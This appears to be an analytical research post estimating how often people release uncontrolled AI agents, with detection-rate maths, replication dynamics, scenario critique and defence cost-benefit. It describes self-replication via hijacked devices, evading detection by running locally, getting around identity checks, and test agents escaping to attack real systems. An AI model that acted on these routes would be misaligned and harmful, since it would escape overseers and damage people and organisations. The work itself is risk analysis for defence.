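Widely used public tests may make open-weight models look better than they are. *How far behind are open models*, a post on the forum LessWrong, compares these tests with private ones and finds that they understate how far open models lag behind closed ones by almost a factor of two. That would turn Epoch AI's estimate of four months into nearly eight. The post also notes that private tests may make open models look worse than they are, because testers often use outside hosting companies that may run the models less well than their developers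 do.

A delay measured this way shows how long ago closed models were as good as today's best open one, not how long open models will take to match today's best closed one. yaroslavvb (2026), in *How far behind is open-source AI?*, calculates that GLM-5.2 matched a closed model released 3.4 months earlier but scored 51 on the index used, compared with 60 for the best closed model. CAISI, the US government's centre for testing AI, found that GLM-5.2 was probably the best open-weight model for hacking at its release but significantly weaker than the strongest closed American models. In April 2026, GPT-5.5 and Claude Mythos Preview made some of the largest advances in hacking that AISI had recorded. AISI cautions that its estimate may not predict when open-weight models will match them.

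If the usual delay holds, it gives a rough date for each skill tier. The table lists these dates for the hacking ability of GPT-5.5, which OpenAI released on 23 April 2026.

| Who could use the capability | What has to happen first | Estimated date |
|---|---|---|
| Tier 1, as long as the provider allows it | OpenAI releases the hosted model | 23 April 2026 |
| Tiers 2 and 3, on a rented machine | An open-weight model matches it, 4–7 months later | Late August to late November 2026 |
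| Tier 1, with no model provider able to stop them | Someone packages the open-weight model with a ready-made agent, perhaps 1–3 months after that (a guess) | Late September 2026 to late February 2027 |
| Tiers 2 and 3, on a home gaming computer | A smaller model matches it, within about a year | By late April 2027 |

The last row uses Epoch AI's finding from August 2025 that models small enough for consumer graphics cards match the best models within a year. If open-weight models took ten months to catch up, as some did in 2025, the second row would move to late February 2027. The dates cover only hacking ability. People in tier 2 would get that ability on the same day as people in tier 3, but they could not build a self-sustaining agent until software could also do the other work they cannot do.

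Because open-weight models match closed ones after only a few months, an estimate for the coming year has to include capabilities that only closed models have today. Suppose a new closed model lowers the skill needed by one standard deviation and cuts preparation from six months to one. Once an open-weight model matched it, self-sustaining releases would rise from 0.05 to 1.6 a year, as calculated earlier. If that happened four to seven months from now, the expected number over the next 12 months would be about 0.7 to 1.1, or 0.6 to 1.0 after allowing for the month of preparation. An estimate based only on the open-weight models already available would give 0.05.

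## Testing the estimate and using it

The worked estimate predicts about 106 short-lived releases a year and, if a suitable model exists, about 0.05 releases a year of self-sustaining agents. Most of the inputs are guesses, so the predictions are worth comparing with known releases. Nobody appears to have published a tally of releases, and the public record to December 2026 seems to contain no confirmed deliberate release.

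| Kind of release | Predicted a year (90% interval) | Known cases |
|---|---|---|
| Tier 1: agent on a hosted model | None, because the provider can stop it | None, though ChaosGPT came close |
| Tier 2: short-lived agent on an open-weight model | 106 (5–2,300) | None confirmed, though some cryptocurrency agents may qualify |
| Tier 3: self-sustaining agent | 0.05 (0.001–2.7) if a suitable model exists | None |

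The match in tier 1 follows from the definition of a release, so it does not support the estimate. In tier 3, the estimate gave only about a 4% chance of a release in a year, after allowing for the possibility that no suitable model exists, so finding no cases was likely whether that figure is right or far too high. Only tier 2 provides a real test, and its prediction conflicts with the record unless outsiders miss nearly all short-lived releases.

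### What an empty record rules out

If the expected number of events is m, the chance of seeing none is e^(−m). This falls to 5% when m is about 3, which gives a shortcut called the rule of three. If no event occurs in T person-years, then with 95% confidence:

**rate < 3 / T**

For 100,000 able people over two years, T is 200,000 person-years and the limit is 15 per million people per year. This assumes that outsiders would have noticed every release. If they notice only a share c, the limit becomes 3 / (T × c).

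| Chance that someone notices a release (c) | Highest rate per million able people a year | Most releases a year |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 15 | 1.5 |
| 10% | 150 | 15 |
| 1% | 1,500 | 150 |
| 0.1% | 15,000 | 1,500 |

If there were ten times as many able people, the rates per million would be a tenth as high, but the limits on total releases would stay the same. The record can therefore be used to test λ even if the count of able people is badly wrong.

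An estimate of 106 releases a year is compatible with two years in which none was noticed only if c, the share of releases that outsiders notice, is below about 1.4%. If outsiders notice one release in ten, the estimate is at least seven times too high. If they notice one in 100, two years with none noticed are seven or eight times as likely with five releases a year as with 106, so the record is evidence for the lower part of the interval.

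Two years may be too long a period, because many people could not have run an agent before OpenClaw appeared in November 2025. Counting only one year doubles every limit in the table. If one of the cryptocurrency agents were confirmed to be a release, the 3 in the formula would become 4.7, which would raise the limits by a little over half.

### How likely anyone is to notice

Bollinger and colleagues compare several ways of hosting an agent and conclude that one running entirely on its owner's hardware leaves "close to zero" outside traces. A cybersecurity director they interviewed thought the most reliable way to detect agents was to watch for traffic to the few companies that run the leading models. This would miss an agent that runs an open-weight model on its own machine, as most agents in tiers 2 and 3 would. A software engineer told them that models on computers costing under $5,000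 reason poorly, which would limit what these agents could do. However, a releaser can rent a better machine for a few dollars an hour.

Companies that rent out machines could look for unusual activity, but a security engineer said of years of attempts to flag it automatically, "we never really succeeded at that". Looking for the characteristic traces of known threats has worked better. If many people released copies of the same packaged agent, the later copies would probably be easier to recognise than the first.

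For an agent on its owner's machine, the only outside evidence may be a report from somebody it contacted. That person has to notice something odd, realise that an AI agent is responsible and choose to report it. Someone else then has to establish that nobody controls the agent, and Bollinger and colleagues found no mechanism that commits governments or companies to investigate. Suppose, for illustration, that one release in five affects a stranger noticeably, one in four of those strangers recognises an agent, one in four of these reports it, and investigators confirm half the reports:

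**0.2 × 0.25 × 0.25 × 0.5 ≈ 0.6%**

At 106 releases a year, this would produce an average of 1.3 known cases in two years and a 27% chance of none, so having no known cases would be unsurprising.

Agents that run longer are easier to notice. An agent with a 0.1% chance of being identified each day has a 0.3% chance of being identified over three days and a 52% chance over two years. Even so, we can learn little from the record about self-sustaining agents because their predicted rate is so low. With perfect detection, it would take 60 years without a case to lower the upper limit on the rate to 0.05 a year.

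Researchers could measure c by running harmless agents that they can stop and recording what share of them outsiders report. If nobody reported any of 100 test agents, the rule of three would put c below 3%. A harmless agent would attract fewer complaints than a reckless one, so the test would probably underestimate c for the releases that matter most.

Employers can more easily count unattended agents. *Detecting Shadow AI* (2026) describes a program that looks for agents on company computers by combining weak signals, such as running software and recent network connections. The program is designed to detect even a short script that calls a model. An employee's unauthorised agent is not usually a release, but counting the agents still running after their owners forgot them would help narrow the range for carelessness.

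Observers can also mistake other events for releases. IBTimes UK's *Rogue AI Agents Spark Cyber Fears* reports that in November 2026, after disruptions at companies including Microsoft and JPMorgan Chase, the US Homeland Security Secretary repeated a contact's suggestion that superintelligence could be responsible. JPMorgan reported a software bug, and Microsoft reported a network-capacity problem. If real releases produce fewer than one known case a year, one false alarm a year would outnumber the known real cases.

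### What two incident lists can reveal

When two lists record the same kind of event independently, their overlap can show how many events neither recorded. Suppose one list contains 30 releases, another contains 20, and six appear on both. The longer list has caught six of the 20 on the shorter one, or 30%. If it catches the same share of all releases, its 30 entries are 30% of the total:

**30 × 20 / 6 = 100**

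Together the lists contain 44 different releases, so about 56 are on neither. An estimate based on six shared cases is rough, and if the lists share no cases, the formula gives no answer.

Copying between lists makes the estimated total too small. If the compilers of the shorter list copied ten more entries from the longer one, both would have 30 entries and they would share 16. The estimated total would fall to 56, leaving only 12 unrecorded releases, although the actual number had not changed. Lists that cover different countries make the estimate too large because they rarely overlap. The estimate also leaves out releases that neither list could have recorded.

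Existing AI incident lists are not independent. The Loss of Control Observatory, run by the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, found 698 incidents in more than 183,000 chatbot transcripts that people shared publicly between October 2025 and March 2026. The OECD's incident monitor repeats the Observatory's figures in *AI Chatbots Increasingly Disobey Instructions and Cause Real-World Harm* (2026) and *Record Surge in AI Loss of Control Incidents Raises Safety Concerns* (2026). The latter reports over 300 incidents in July, nearly twice June's number. These lists also record AI systems that deceive or disobey their users. As Bollinger and colleagues point out, the Observatory's transcripts are not evidence of AI operating autonomously in the wild, so even a complete list would not count releases.

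Hosting companies' abuse records and reports from the public would make a better pair, because they come from different kinds of evidence. But one person interviewed by Bollinger and colleagues considered it "deeply unlikely" that companies would share safety data voluntarily, so this comparison would probably require regulation.

### The Rogue Replication Timeline

Ånestrand's scenario, published in May 2025, makes a dated projection that readers can compare with events. In it, a model able to replicate without human control appears in early 2026, and a sufficiently capable open model follows about six months later. People release agents built on that open model, often with some cryptocurrency to get started, and there are about 100,000 such agents by November 2026.

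Ånestrand attributes the number to an analysis called the "Rogue AI Count Forecast", which estimates the level at which bottlenecks make further growth difficult. The November figure is below that level. Ånestrand told a reader that the more powerful agents later in the scenario are too large for their population to exceed a few million. The limit therefore seems to be computing power rather than the number of willing people.

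Growth has to be fast to reach 100,000 in the five months from mid-2026. If people released 100 agents at the start, the number would have to double about every 15 days. Ånestrand divides the 100,000 by purpose and gives a reason for each share:

| Purpose | Share | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Earning money | 70% | People supply starting funds, and agents that focus on money can pay for more copies |
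| Cyberwarfare | 20% | States supply resources and can hide their involvement |
| Miscellaneous | 7% | People give instructions that range from helping others to doing whatever the agent wants |
| Destruction | 3% | Governments remove these agents first, but others turn destructive and replace them |

These are shares of running agents, not of releases. The same split would result if people released equal numbers of money-earning and destructive agents, but the money-earning ones had 23 times as many surviving copies. The 3% is therefore a poor guide to how many people have malicious intent.

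Nothing in the public record to December 2026 resembles this population, which would have been hard to miss. *What if Agent 4 breaks out*, a post Ånestrand wrote while planning the scenario, describes the scenario's first uncontrolled agents as unsophisticated and their existence as "widely known". In the scenario, government teams hunt for the agents and the public briefly panics. Renting one A100 processor for each of 100,000 agents would cost $2.4 million to $4.8 million a day, unless the agents hijacked machines instead. If each agent had even a one in 1,000 chance of becoming a confirmed case, there would be about 100 such cases. Some of the cyberwarfare agents might stay secret, but cyberwarfare agents make up only a fifth of the total.

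The scenario probably put the necessary capability too early. According to Geo News' *Anthropic warns rogue AI could hijack internet, become impossible to shut down* (2026), Anthropic found in October that models with 30 billion parameters or fewer could do many of the tasks needed for self-replication but struggled to complete the whole process reliably. Anthropic suggested that they might do so by the end of 2026 if they kept improving at the same rate. Larger open-weight models may have been closer.

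The failed projection is good evidence against rapid copying in 2026, but weak evidence about how many people are willing to release agents, because hundreds of people could have released agents that stopped within days. The same growth could still happen later, once agents can reliably copy themselves and pay for the copies.

### From releases to surviving agents

Most releases would probably end without serious harm. Two more factors are needed to estimate how many would not:

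**harmful surviving agents a year = λ × s × h**

Here s is the share of released agents that keep running after their initial funding runs out, and h is the share of these survivors that cause serious harm. The following figures are illustrative and assume that a suitable model exists. If one in 1,000 short-lived agents unexpectedly keeps running and one in 100 of those causes serious harm, 106 releases produce about 0.001 harmful survivors a year. If one in five self-sustaining agents survives and one in ten of those causes serious harm, 0.05 releases also produce 0.001. The short-lived releases would produce ten times as many harmful survivors if one in 100 survived, so the guess about survival determines which group is more dangerous.

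The formula leaves out agents that do their damage before they stop, such as one that could wipe data within hours. An estimate of total harm has to add the harm from these agents separately.

The estimate also treats each survivor as a single agent. Let R be the average number of copies an agent makes before it stops running. If R is below 1, each surviving agent leads to an average of 1 / (1 − R) agents, counting itself, which is two when R is 0.5 and 100 when R is 0.99. If R is above 1, the population can keep growing until it runs short of computing power. In a simple model where agents copy themselves and stop at constant rates, the chance that one agent's line never dies out is then 1 − 1/R, or 9% when R is 1.1 and 50% when R is 2. In the same model, a population of agents that last 30 days on average would double every 15 days if R were about 2.4.

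A modest improvement in defence can have a large effect if R is close to 1. Reducing copying by a tenth would lower an R of 1.1 to 0.99, and every line of agents would eventually die out. The same reduction would barely help if R were 5, because it would only lower R to 4.5.

Nobody knows what R would be outside a laboratory. Sceptics argue that models are too large to move efficiently and that enough computing power would be hard to find. Anthropic replies that agents could hijack cheap internet-connected devices, and it demonstrated replication on a simplified test network. Ciaran Martin, former head of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, called this an interesting technical paper with some exaggeration by a vendor. Anthropic's test shows that copying is possible, but not that R would stay above 1 on real networks, where owners repair their machines.

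The last step is to estimate how much harm an incident does. Righetti does this for biology. In his AI scenario, the yearly risk of an epidemic rises from 0.15% to 1%, which adds 12,000 expected deaths a year. This implies an average of about 1.4 million deaths per epidemic. Past epidemics give some guidance on that average, but there is no comparable record for uncontrolled agents.

### Prevention and response

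Preventing half of all releases has very different effects depending on how many there are:

| Expected releases a year | Chance of at least one | Chance after halving releases |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 99.995% | 99.3% |
| 1 | 63% | 39% |
| 0.1 | 9.5% | 4.9% |

If we expect ten releases a year, halving that rate barely changes the chance of at least one. Bringing that chance below 10% would require preventing about 99% of releases, which strengthens the case for limiting released agents' survival and the damage they do. If we expect only 0.1 releases a year, halving that rate nearly halves the chance of any release.

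Preventing releases can still be worthwhile when there are only ten a year. If each release does a little damage, halving the number of releases halves the total damage. If only one in 100 causes serious harm, the expected number of serious incidents is 0.1 a year, and halving releases reduces the chance of one just as much as halving the share of agents that survive. The choice between these two approaches then depends on which is easier. Changing the behaviour of a million people with many different motives is difficult, while a few hosting companies could shut down many agents sooner.

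Carelessness accounts for nearly two-thirds of the predicted short-lived releases, so agent programs could prevent many of them by including a reliable off switch or by stopping unless the owner checks in. A malicious person could remove either safeguard. For self-sustaining agents, delaying the publication of a suitable open-weight model would keep tier 3 empty for longer.

Response measures depend on people having a reason to cooperate. In Ånestrand's scenario, a cloud company notices suspicious accounts but does not report them, because the authorities would probably confiscate its computers without compensation. The company or one of its employees sells the model instead. Governments also require hosting companies to verify customers' identities, but many agents get around this by hacking or persuading people to help them. The scenario is fictional, but compensating companies that report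 and shut down an uncontrolled agent is a practical remedy for the failure to report.

### When an order of magnitude is enough

An estimate with a 20-fold uncertainty can still settle a decision if the answer is the same across most of the range. A measure pays for itself when λ is above a break-even point:

**break-even λ = yearly cost / (share of damage prevented × average damage per release)**

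All the inputs below are illustrative.

| Measure | Yearly cost | Damage prevented | Average damage per release | Break-even λ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Off switch in a popular agent program | $40,000 | 1/2 | $20,000 | 4 |
| National team to track short-lived agents | $2 million | 1/5 | $20,000 | 500 |
| Preparations to remove a self-sustaining agent | $10 million | 1/2 | $10 billion | 0.002 |

The off switch is worth its cost anywhere in the interval of 5 to 2,300 releases a year, so a better estimate would not change the decision.

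The tracking team is harder to judge. Damage adds up across releases, so the relevant figure is the mean, about 590 a year. That is just above the break-even point of 500, while the median of 106 is far below it. A funder would need better data on the most extreme possibilities before spending the money.

For self-sustaining agents, the mean is about 0.95 releases a year if a suitable model exists, or 0.19 if the chance of one existing is one in five. The lower figure is nearly 100 times the break-even point. But that break-even point assumes average damage of $10 billion, which is a guess. If the average were $100 million, the break-even point would be 0.2, slightly above the lower figure. Research into how much harm such an agent could do might therefore be more useful than a better count of the people able to release one.

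### Agents that got out during tests

In 2026 there was much better evidence of agents reaching external systems during tests than of people releasing agents. In July, OpenAI's agents left a test environment and broke into systems at Hugging Face. The Week's *How worried should we be about rogue AI agents?* reports that, days after OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed their own incidents, the UK AI Security Institute found that two agents it was testing had acted against real people and organisations without permission.

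These incidents were escapes rather than releases, and some experts blame poor containment. In Gulf News' *Worries about an AI internet takeover gain new urgency among doomsday scenarios*, the computer scientist Vishal Misra says the agents did what they were trained to do in an environment with very weak security. Juan Andrés Guerrero-Saade, a security researcher who sits on an OpenAI advisory council, calls the Hugging Face case negligence. If testers had known that an agent might become impossible to stop and continued anyway, the incident would be closer to a careless release.

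Comparing the number of known cases would exaggerate how much more common escapes are than deliberate releases. Organisations that run tests keep detailed logs and have recently published some of their failures, whereas a hobbyist who releases an agent has good reason to stay silent. Even with logs, detection can be slow. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July, and according to IBTimes UK, OpenAI detected unusual activity on 19 July and disclosed its involvement two days later. An outsider would find it much harder to trace an anonymous person's agent.

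Deliberate release and escape from a test also require different kinds of prevention. Only a few organisations test the most capable models, so regulators could inspect every test environment and require a working shutdown procedure. They cannot inspect the homes and rented servers of a million able people. Measures that help victims detect and remove an agent would work in both cases.
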